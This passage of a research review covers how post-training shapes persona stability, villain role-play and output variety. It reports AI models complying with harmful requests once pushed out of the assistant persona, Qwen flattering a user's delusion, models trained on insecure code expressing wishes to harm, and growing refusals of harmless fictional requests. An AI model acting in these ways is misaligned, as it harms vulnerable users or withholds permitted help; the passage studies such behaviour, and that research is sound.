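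The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily out to hurt anyone. This is weak evidence against refusal as the main cause. If the models had mainly been avoiding dangerous content, the largest drop would probably have come between the egoists and the villains.

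In one example of this failure, a manipulative queen meets a suspicious king outside his tower and tries to get inside. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which the queen insults the king and he threatens her physically. Claude still portrayed bad people, but it replaced their scheming with open aggression, which is arguably no less hostile. Yi and colleagues intended the acting instruction to separate limits in ability from refusals. It probably makes refusals rarer, but a low score could still partly reflect answers in which a model deliberately softened the character.

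Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' poor portrayals of villains, but their data only partly support this. They report that models struggle most with traits such as deceit and selfishness. Negative traits did draw larger average deductions than positive ones (3.41 compared with 3.16), but villains described as loyal averaged 3.74, more than those described as manipulative (3.39) or cruel (3.33). They also argue that Claude models do badly because of their strong safety training. The Claude models ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 for villains, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lowest. The study ranked only finished assistants, so it can't show how well any of them would have played villains before post-training.

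Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, come closer to isolating the cause. They gave five open models similarly detailed profiles of 211 characters, about half of them immoral. In scenes with three characters, every model scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when most of the cast was immoral. Scores differed little between characters from famous works and newly invented ones, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap.

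They also compared a model after SFT with the same model after DPO. GPT-4o judged the scenes, and higher scores are better.

| Measure | Characters | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | Moral | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Fidelity to the character | Immoral | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Quality of the storyline | Moral | 32.5 | 46.1 |
| Quality of the storyline | Immoral | 26.7 | 40.0 |

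DPO improved the storylines for both groups but roughly halved the fidelity of immoral characters. After SFT, the difference in fidelity between the groups was not statistically significant. This comparison is the best evidence here that preference training makes a model worse at playing immoral characters, but it comes from one pair of checkpoints and does not show what SFT had already changed.

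Some of the ability to take other perspectives seems to remain in the finished models. Jun and colleagues narrowed the gap significantly by changing only how the program selects tokens. Their method is designed to amplify the parts of a profile that the model tends to neglect. Because the model's parameters stayed the same, the part of the ability that the method recovered had only been suppressed.

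Their experiment with rewritten profiles is harder to interpret. Rewriting moral characters as immoral lowered the scores of two large models in the scenes by about 20 and 22 points, more than twice the gap between ordinary moral and immoral characters. Rewriting immoral characters as moral raised the scores by less than 4 points. Morality alone would not produce such unequal changes, so the rewriting may have made some of the profiles less coherent.

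Developers may be willing to accept some loss of this kind. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness in role-play, particularly with villains. A convincing manipulator in a novel uses techniques that would also work on a real person, and the model can't always predict where its text will be used.

### Weak students and difficult users

Safety training is a less likely explanation when the character is merely bad at something like school mathematics, where a wrong answer harms nobody. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) tested whether models could solve mathematics problems as a low-performing person would, which a trainee teacher might want for practice. Accuracy fell unevenly across models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old, changed their behaviour little. Training that rewards correct answers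 could explain the result, although the experiment did not test that directly.

Playing an ordinary user is also difficult for an assistant. Developers often have one language model play the user while they test another, because recruiting people for every test is slow. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes simulated users that wrote long, polite turns full of explanations and cooperated more than people do. As a result, the tests overestimated how well assistants would perform with real users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that stronger assistants were not always better at playing the user.

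In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty by treating prediction as two steps. A base model in effect infers from the conversation what kind of person is speaking, then predicts what such a person would write. A few lines of chat fit many kinds of people, so its predictions vary widely. Post-training fixes much of the speaker's personality in advance, so the conversation has less influence on it.

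Researchers compared seven base models with their assistant versions on real conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with language models and dialogues between people working together on a task. As in *Predicting vs. Acting*, the assistants predicted their own text far better than human text, while the base models predicted the two about equally well. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the base models just continued the conversation while the assistants were instructed to simulate the user.

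The base models sometimes wrote turns that did not belong in the conversation, and they could lose track of what the person wanted in a long exchange. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model write several possible replies and an assistant select one without changing it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments, so an assistant can help judge which reply fits a person even when it is poor at writing one.

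## How firmly the assistant persona holds

Developers use post-training to give a model a character that stays the same whoever is talking to it, but this makes the model less convincing as a villain, a weak student or an ordinary user. In January 2026, researchers tracked models as they left the assistant persona during conversations. In a December 2025 study, models told to play someone else slid back toward the assistant.

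### Locating the assistant among other characters

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses this space to map the characters that three open assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, can play.

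They drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost. In each role, a model answered 240 questions under five differently worded instructions, which made 1,200 answers. A judge model rated how fully the model had taken on the role. The researchers threw out the failures and averaged the activations of the rest, so that each role became a single point. (A role became two points if the model sometimes played it fully and sometimes only as an AI with a few of its traits.)

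They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on. The leading direction was much the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay toward one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other. When a model answered the questions as itself, its activations lay only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role at the professional end. On the next nine directions, they lay at least 27% of the way in from either end.

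Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation across all fully played roles. This axis is broadly aligned with the leading direction. In Qwen, the traits associated with the assistant end include "transparent", "grounded" and "flexible", while those associated with the other end include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". "Flexible" here presumably describes an accommodating character rather than a model with a wide range.

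To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations while the models answered. When Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked its name, it normally gave its own name and said it was a language model. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A stronger push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

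The moderate push added no knowledge about software developers, so the model must already have been able to inhabit the role fully. This is further evidence that this ability was suppressed, although the test recorded only whose perspective an answer took, not how well the model portrayed the character. It also shows why the model's developers might want the suppression, since a model that fully inhabits a role may claim to be human.

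### The same direction in base models

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 the answers that its assistant version had written, repeated the analysis and found nearly the same leading direction. The agreement is partly due to both models processing the same text, since answers written in the role of a ghost differ from those written in the role of a consultant, whichever model processes them.

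In a more informative test, the researchers added the axis from the assistants to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the assistant end made the base models write more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The base models therefore already had a helpful professional among their characters, and post-training added further associations, such as being an AI.

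The same push made Llama less likely to describe itself as "creative", "curious" or "open-minded". Some of an assistant's blandness may therefore come from how pretraining data portray the role of helpful professional. This would fit Fortier and colleagues' finding that base models settled on a few metaphors after a single cheerful opening line. But Gemma's self-descriptions instead became less outgoing and less anxious.

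### What keeps a model in role and what moves it away

Anthropic's account of persona drift draws on conversations from the same research. Three other language models played the users, in 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. The models being studied moved away from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like talks and debates about AI, but stayed near their usual place when helping with writing or code.

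For each assistant, Lu and colleagues also grouped about 15,000 user messages by content and looked at where the next answer fell on the axis.

| Messages that kept the model near the assistant end | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Bounded tasks, such as writing a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demanding to know what its experience is like |
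| Editing and refining a draft | Asking for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosing emotional distress |

In creative work, a model stayed in the assistant role when asked to tighten a draft, but moved away from it when asked to make the text rougher and more ironic. Some movement away from the persona on the axis is therefore just a model doing what a writer asked.

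The data fit an immediate response to each message better than the gradual loosening that "drift" suggests. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. A therapy-like conversation probably finishes far from the assistant end largely because the user's messages have become more personal.

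Leaving the persona isn't harmful in itself. In another experiment, the first message put a model in one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. Models whose first answer lay further from the assistant end complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

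The danger is clearer in single conversations. In one, a simulated user who was not trying to make Qwen misbehave became convinced that they were developing a new theory of machine consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but its activations moved away from the assistant end as the user pushed back. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality, and later called them a pioneer.

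The users in these conversations were simulated, so the rate of such failures among real users is unknown. The three assistants either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off, and none was a frontier model even in January 2026. Anthropic's description of the models as "only loosely tethered" to the persona therefore applies to these three and may not hold for current products.

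### Activation capping and what it costs

If unwanted behaviour begins when activations leave the assistant's usual range, a program can stop them from leaving. Pushing a model toward the assistant end all the time would do this, but Anthropic warns that it risks damaging the model's abilities. Lu and colleagues instead use activation capping, which intervenes only below a threshold:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

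Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10. An activation at position 14 doesn't change, because the smaller of 14 − 10 and 0 is 0. For an activation at position 6, the smaller of 6 − 10 and 0 is −4, so the formula adds 4v and moves the activation to position 10. The formula changes only the component of the activation that lies along the axis.

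Capping worked best when applied to several layers at once, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. The researchers set the threshold near the average position of ordinary assistant answers, so capping probably adjusts many of those answers slightly, although Anthropic describes it as leaving most behaviour alone.

Capping doesn't change a model's parameters, so the same model can be tested with and without it. This makes it an unusually direct way to measure what a model loses when it is made more reliable. Lu and colleagues tested reliability with 1,100 adversarial prompts that give the model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. They checked for any loss of ability with four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

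They report that capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the benchmark scores, some of which rose slightly. Anthropic's summary of the same research puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Without capping, at least 65% of each model's responses were harmful, so even a 60% cut would leave more than a quarter of responses harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so the chosen setting would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

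In the conversation about machine consciousness, a capped Qwen gave more measured answers to the same user messages and did not reinforce the delusion. Capped models also encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people.

The benchmark results suggest that a firmer persona does little harm to ordinary ability. They are much weaker evidence about flexibility, because none of the four tests measures variety, fiction, the prediction of other people's text or steerability toward other values. The table of messages gives a reason to expect some loss of flexibility, because requests for a particular author's voice are among those that move a model down the axis, and capping would move it back up. This might affect the model's fiction in ways that a mathematics test can't detect.

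### The persona selection model

The presence of the axis in base models suggests that post-training works largely by choosing a character. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, call this account the persona selection model. Under this model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers and cite the Assistant Axis as part of their evidence.

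Their account treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character would write such an answer, so it predicts that the model will become more like that character in other ways too. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States had 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have done. Models that learned to insert security flaws into code also expressed a desire to harm people, but not when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. On this account, the request matters because a flaw written on request suggests an obedient programmer rather than a malicious one.

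If the account is right, post-training should leave most of the other characters intact, and much of the flexibility that seems lost should only be suppressed. Some evidence supports this. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison of base and post-trained models in which under 1% of the internal features were specific to the post-trained model. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and, as a base model might, continued the file instead of writing a poem.

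But the Assistant also affects text that it isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that said a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. In this small, clean example, post-training made the model worse at predicting what somebody else would write.

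Marks and colleagues don't think current evidence settles how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. On one view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals in its output belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On an intermediate view, post-training teaches the network when to switch characters. For example, training that rewarded engagement could produce a network that switches to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if none of the characters has that aim.

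They also expect that much larger amounts of post-training could teach behaviour that no pretraining character had. One study they cite found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they had the impression that the account did not become less useful that year, but they did not measure this.

The account can explain almost any result, which is a weakness. Assistants make mistakes that people rarely would, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is simulating a sensible character but lacks the ability to do it properly. This may be true, but the same explanation would cover most behaviour that doesn't look human. Some of the supporting results could also have come out the other way without counting against the theory. If training on insecure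 code had not made models malicious, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers. Correct predictions published before an experiment would be stronger evidence.

The figure of under 1% is also uncertain. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would overstate how much carries over.

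### Assigned characters fade

An assistant can also lose a character that a user has given it. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families. An instruction at the start of each dialogue assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and the computer HAL 9000. The dialogues ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats.

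Some of the dialogues were interviews about the character's life and tastes. Others consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, to see how the length of the conversation affected the answers. They also ran every dialogue without an assigned character to see how each model behaved by default.

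The models' style, consistency and knowledge of their character all declined, more steeply with ordinary requests than in interviews. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and toward the default model's. The researchers also searched for sets of words that distinguished a character's answers from default ones, and found 41% fewer by the last round. The characters were fading into the assistant rather than into arbitrary behaviour. Larger models lost less, but even the largest tested showed a significant decline.

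From the start, models with an assigned character generally followed instructions less well than the same models without one. In the interviews, their performance on general instructions improved as the character faded. Luz de Araujo and colleagues interpret this as the models returning to their default behavior, not getting better at role-play. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the dialogues went on, which is useful to a developer.

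For users who want the character, the fading is a loss. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor meant to teach by asking questions. If it gradually starts explaining things directly, its answers may all be correct, but the teaching method is lost. The models also refused harmless questions more often as the interviews went on. Gemma 3, playing a witch, at first gave dark advice on how to stage a massacre for a television show. After 102 rounds, it refused to help, even though the massacre was fictional.

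The dialogues were artificial, and a language model did most of the scoring, though its scores agreed substantially, if imperfectly, with a human rater's. The study also tested no base models, so it can't show how much post-training contributes to the fading. A base model might lose a character just as quickly but turn into something other than an assistant.

### Why models leave the default and return to it

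Users' requests partly explain why models leave the assistant persona within 15 turns yet return to it over 100 rounds. Requests for recipes and travel plans are bounded and practical, like those that kept models near the assistant end of the axis in Lu and colleagues' conversations. Dozens of such requests repeatedly prompt a model playing a vampire to act as an assistant.

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant end. They moved further when the user asked about the character's background, but moved back when the user asked how a hobby trader should do research. After Qwen had given several explanations of this sort, its activations were in the assistant's normal range again. It then refused the next unethical request in half of the repeated runs, although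 it had consistently complied with earlier ones.

Characters also faded in the interviews, where nearly every question invited the model to stay in role, so the kind of request can't be the whole explanation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the instruction that assigned the character, and the model falls back on what it learned in training. They attribute this tendency to pretraining, but the model's default answers included phrases identifying it as an AI, an identity that comes largely from post-training.

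The two sets of results are compatible if a model defaults to the assistant persona when little in the context prompts it to adopt another. A distressed user or a question about consciousness can prompt a change in a single message, while an instruction given 100 rounds ago may no longer have that effect. If this is right, a stronger tendency to return to the assistant persona would make the model safer for a vulnerable user but less useful to someone who wants a lasting character.

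This explanation combines studies that used different models and measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked activations, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues judged the text. Measuring activations along the Assistant Axis during the long dialogues would test the explanation by showing whether a fading character moves toward the assistant end or only loses its distinctive style.

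## What changes with model size

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept to an assigned character better than smaller ones in long dialogues. Since 2021, researchers have claimed more broadly that a large enough model can become a reliable assistant while losing little or none of its other abilities. If they are right, results from small open models overstate the loss in the much larger models that most people use.

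The effect of model size depends on the ability being measured. On tests with a correct answer, large models lose little from assistant training and sometimes gain. Studies have found conflicting effects of size on forgetting. The loss of variety seems to grow with size.

### Scores and gaps

A study of model size can report how well an assistant scores or how far it falls short of its base model. Both numbers can rise as models get larger, as in this table of invented scores.

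| Invented model | Base model's score | Assistant's score | Gap | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Large | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The large assistant is the better choice of the two, even though the large model lost 20 points in post-training and the small one lost only 4. A study that tested only the assistants would show a clear improvement with size but miss that the loss from post-training also grew.

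An assistant can also lose more points than another while keeping a larger share of its base model's score. If the large assistant scored 73, it would lose 7 points and keep 91% of its base model's score, compared with 4 points and 90% for the small one.

In Li and colleagues' ranking test on Lambada, the larger Llama 2 assistant ranked the right word higher than the smaller one did, but chat training had worsened both models' results by the same amount.

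A trend in one ability need not hold for another. A model can become better at answering questions while its stories become more alike.

### Small models lost and large models gained

Askell and colleagues tested whether their assistant prompt, made up of fourteen invented conversations, made models worse at programming. They used seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Versions with extra training on Python wrote programs for two tests, HumanEval and QuixBugs, with and without the prompt. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better.

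Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the small models, which can't have forgotten how to program because a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged. On Lambada, the prompt lowered performance slightly, by an amount that did not depend significantly on model size. The result was the same when they trained the models to respond without the prompt as they would with it, a method they call context distillation. So even this early study supported the claim on programming but not on Lambada, and they warned that heavier training might still reduce performance.

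Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied that heavier training, RLHF, to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their base models on seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, TriviaQA, three sets of science questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

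After alignment training, the small models' average accuracy fell, which Bai and colleagues call a severe alignment tax. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on questions asked without examples (zero-shot) and stayed level on questions asked after a few worked examples (few-shot). TriviaQA was the only test on which these two models did not beat their base models. Bai and colleagues give "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises large models' abilities.

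Bai and colleagues explain the effect of model size partly by forgetting. They cite Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that larger models are much less vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a network learns new ones. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation. In the 2021 results, small models did worse even though only the prompt had changed, so they could not have forgotten anything, which is a reason to doubt that forgetting explains the whole effect.

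The feedback may also have suited the large models better. People judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so a small model had to learn from judgements about text quite unlike its own. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible caveat and warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

Larger reward models also lost less accuracy when two training aims conflicted. Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which score an assistant's answers, on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, two aims that often conflict. When they increased the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. This is good evidence that a large model can learn when each aim applies. However, the result covers only reward models, and an assistant trained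 on their scores could still lose flexibility.

### How much of the gain is better instruction following

A base model given a question without examples has to infer what kind of answer should follow, and a few worked examples show it. If RLHF had mainly improved the large models' knowledge or reasoning, they should have gained on few-shot questions too. They didn't, so most of the zero-shot gain probably came from understanding the request better. The exception may fit this explanation, because web pages contain many lists of trivia questions with answers, so a base model hardly needs examples to recognise the format.

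The programming results show the same pattern. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with extra training on Python, using feedback that contained almost no code. On HumanEval, the small models got worse and the larger ones improved. But putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF. When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF models did no better than the models they started from.

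The gain is therefore mostly convenience, but the finding that the large models had no average loss still holds. The assistant gives better answers to users who don't want to write examples, and those who do write them lose nothing on most of these tests.

In one of the experiments, Bai and colleagues let the 52-billion-parameter models write up to 100 programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. This also bears on variety, because extra attempts do little for a model that keeps writing the same program. The RLHF model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts when each used its best sampling settings, so it had kept enough variety to be useful in programming.

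The same research also found narrowing that the seven tests could not detect. The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as plain language models to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". In a reworded test, the large models' gender associations resembled those of a base model at a lower temperature, as one would expect if training had sharpened existing preferences. A developer may want a model to avoid gendered words, but this still changes the range of text the model produces, and it happened in models that appeared to have lost no ability.

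### Forgetting does not follow one trend

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that forgetting became more severe as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Harmon and colleagues correctly cite it as evidence that forgetting increases with size, but Shenfeld and colleagues cite it among works suggesting that forgetting diminishes.

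Its results are less alarming for large models than that sounds. Luo, Yang and colleagues took four sizes of BLOOMZ, which had already been instruction-trained, and trained each one on five writing tasks in sequence, from simplifying text to composing headlines. After each task they tested the models' older abilities. The table gives scores before and after the whole sequence. The figure in brackets measures forgetting as the fall in score divided by the original score, averaged over the five stages, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the two scores.

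| Size | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 (9.5%) | 47.4 → 42.0 (6.7%) | 36.8 → 27.3 (18.0%) |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 (10.7%) | 48.3 → 45.0 (6.5%) | 42.7 → 30.1 (24.3%) |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 (14.6%) | 56.2 → 47.0 (11.1%) | 48.3 → 31.4 (27.6%) |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 (18.4%) | 59.2 → 49.2 (13.6%) | 48.8 → 33.1 (26.8%) |

Larger models mostly forget more, with small exceptions in reasoning and reading. But the largest model still finishes with the highest score in every column. The researchers suggest that larger models decline more because they start with higher scores.

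MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Harmon and colleagues' correction for guessing implies that the largest model could answer about 10.8% of the questions without guessing before the training and under 1% afterwards. The smallest could answer about 2.9% before and scored below chance afterwards. Both lost nearly all the ability that the test could detect, and the larger model appears to have lost more mainly because it could answer more questions before the training.

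This does not explain the results for mT0, a model with a different architecture, which Luo, Yang and colleagues also trained, in two sizes. The version with 3.7 billion parameters started above the one with 1.2 billion on both MMLU and reasoning but ended below it on both (20.1% compared with 22.5% on MMLU, and 38.4% compared with 40.2% on reasoning).

The learning rate may have contributed, because the researchers used the same one for every model size. Joshi and colleagues showed that the learning rate strongly affects forgetting, and a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one.

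Harmon and colleagues found the opposite trend in their own measurements. Larger models forgot less when developers turned them from base models into assistants. They also forgot marginally less after further pretraining on code or mathematics. These results are more impressive because a larger model has more to forget. With the same correction for guessing, a model that scores 70% on four-option questions can forget at most 60% of them, while one that scores 85% can forget up to 80%.

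The gains from assistant training may also depend on size, but the paper contradicts itself about how. It reports in one passage that larger models gain more, and in three others that they gain less. Smaller gains in larger models would be unsurprising, since a model that already answers 85% of questions correctly can improve on only the remaining 15%.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT experiment on chemistry questions with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found the same trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping old skills at every size. The larger models started with better general ability, but they too lost a substantial amount of it when they reached high accuracy on the new questions. This experiment covered only SFT, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of reinforcement learning changes with size. Thede and colleagues, who trained finished assistants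 for legal and medical work, found no consistent trend with size in CapTrack either.

Differences in training may explain the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues measured developers' assistant training, which covers many tasks and can be adjusted for each model size. The other researchers trained finished models on much narrower material. Size may therefore help a model keep its skills during broad, carefully tuned training but give it little protection when someone specialises it later. Testing this would require an experiment that varied both model size and the breadth of the training data.

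### Predicting people

Larger models are better at predicting group opinions. In SimBench, Hu and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points.

This trend in the score is a reason for survey researchers to prefer a larger model, but it is little evidence of how much flexibility instruction tuning removes. A larger assistant could score better overall because it understands requests better, even if instruction tuning hurt its performance on divisive questions as much as it hurts a smaller model's, or more.

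Binz and colleagues' comparison on Psych-201 gives less support to the claim, because nearly every post-trained model did worse than its base model, so no size reliably avoided the loss. The gap was wider in newer generations of Qwen, but this can't be attributed to size because generations also differ in their data and training methods.

### Variety declines as assistants grow

The claim is weakest for variety. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 assistants 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently. They wrote 100 of the prompts, such as requests for a riddle or an African capital, and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

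Two answers counted as distinct only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names counted as one. A classifier trained on the researchers' own judgements sorted the answers. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

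A second measure, utility, also takes quality into account. Each answer is rated from 1 to 10, repeats score zero, and each later answer has 80% of the weight of the one before, because the user may stop asking. A model that writes one answer rated 8 and then repeats it nine times has a utility of about 1.8, while a model that writes ten different answers, each rated 4, has a utility of 4. The table gives the results for two families of open models.

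| Model | Parameters | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Among the Gemma models, variety falls with each increase in size. Among the Llama models, it falls overall but not steadily, and the 405-billion-parameter model gave more distinct answers than the 70-billion one. Those two Llama models come from different releases, so differences in post-training may matter as much as size. GPT-4o also gave slightly more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini (2.88 compared with 2.65).

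Some of the small models' variety has little value. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of all 20 assistants but had the lowest utility in its family. Utility in the Llama family was highest at 8 billion parameters, where answers were still varied and reasonably good. But Gemma's smallest model was the best in its family on both measures.

A large model is still the better choice for someone who wants a single answer. When only the first answer counted, the larger Gemma and Llama models did better than the smaller ones. The larger models lost this advantage as later answers counted for more, because they were more likely to repeat themselves.

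When the conversation required it, large assistants could also give more varied answers than they gave by default. When the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer each time, with all the earlier answers still in view, the models roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. An instruction to be original helped only slightly. The eight writers were the researchers themselves, all from one institution, so a more mixed group would probably have set a higher standard.

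#### The gap between base models and assistants

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show whether post-training makes large assistants less varied or large models are less varied from the start. In May 2026, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues) compared base models with their released assistants at four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion.

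Every model wrote stories that began with "Once upon a time". Another language model then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, including its location, genre and main character's name. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each feature and averaged the results.

In both families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants wrote less varied ones, so larger models lost more variety in becoming assistants. Random errors probably don't explain the increase among base models, since larger base models generally write more coherent text.

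Larger assistants still mostly produced less variety than smaller ones when Springer and colleagues tried to increase it. In one test, they had the assistants brainstorm ideas before writing. In another, they had them write several stories in one conversation and told them to make the stories different. Writing several together helped most, but the assistants' stories were still less varied than the base models'. Only Llama avoided the decline, and only when writing several stories together. Its variety then stayed roughly constant across sizes, but the gap still widened because the base models' variety kept rising.

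Differences in the prompts may have inflated the gap between base models and assistants at every size. The base models continued opening words, while the assistants answered requests, and Fortier and colleagues showed that one cheerful line of assistant text can narrow a base model's output. The difference in prompts would explain why the gap widens with model size only if larger base models narrowed more when prompted like an assistant, which this experiment did not test.

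#### Why larger models may lose more

Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the post-training data more closely. If the stories in that data belong to only three genres, a small model may learn the pattern loosely and sometimes write in other genres from its pretraining data. A large model learns the pattern more exactly and writes in those three. Its greater ability to learn then reduces variety, because the post-training stories cover fewer genres than the pretraining data.

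Their training experiments support this. Models that gave a higher probability to post-training examples they had not seen also wrote less varied text, and training on more examples reduced variety further. Real models match the examples imperfectly, and either more examples or more parameters can bring them closer. More examples would not reduce the variety of a model's text if the model already matched them exactly.

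This explanation implies that the loss of variety depends partly on the training data. To test this, Springer and colleagues trained models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with 5, 14 or 48 equally common topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics wrote stories about a wider range of topics. If larger models copy their data more faithfully, they should also copy the variety in a broad dataset more faithfully, so the loss of variety need not grow with model size for every dataset.

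The same researchers pretrained their own models in three sizes and trained them all on the same SFT data. These models give weaker support for the trend. The table shows the average entropy of the models' stories.

| Parameters | Base model | After SFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 1.38 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 1.83 |
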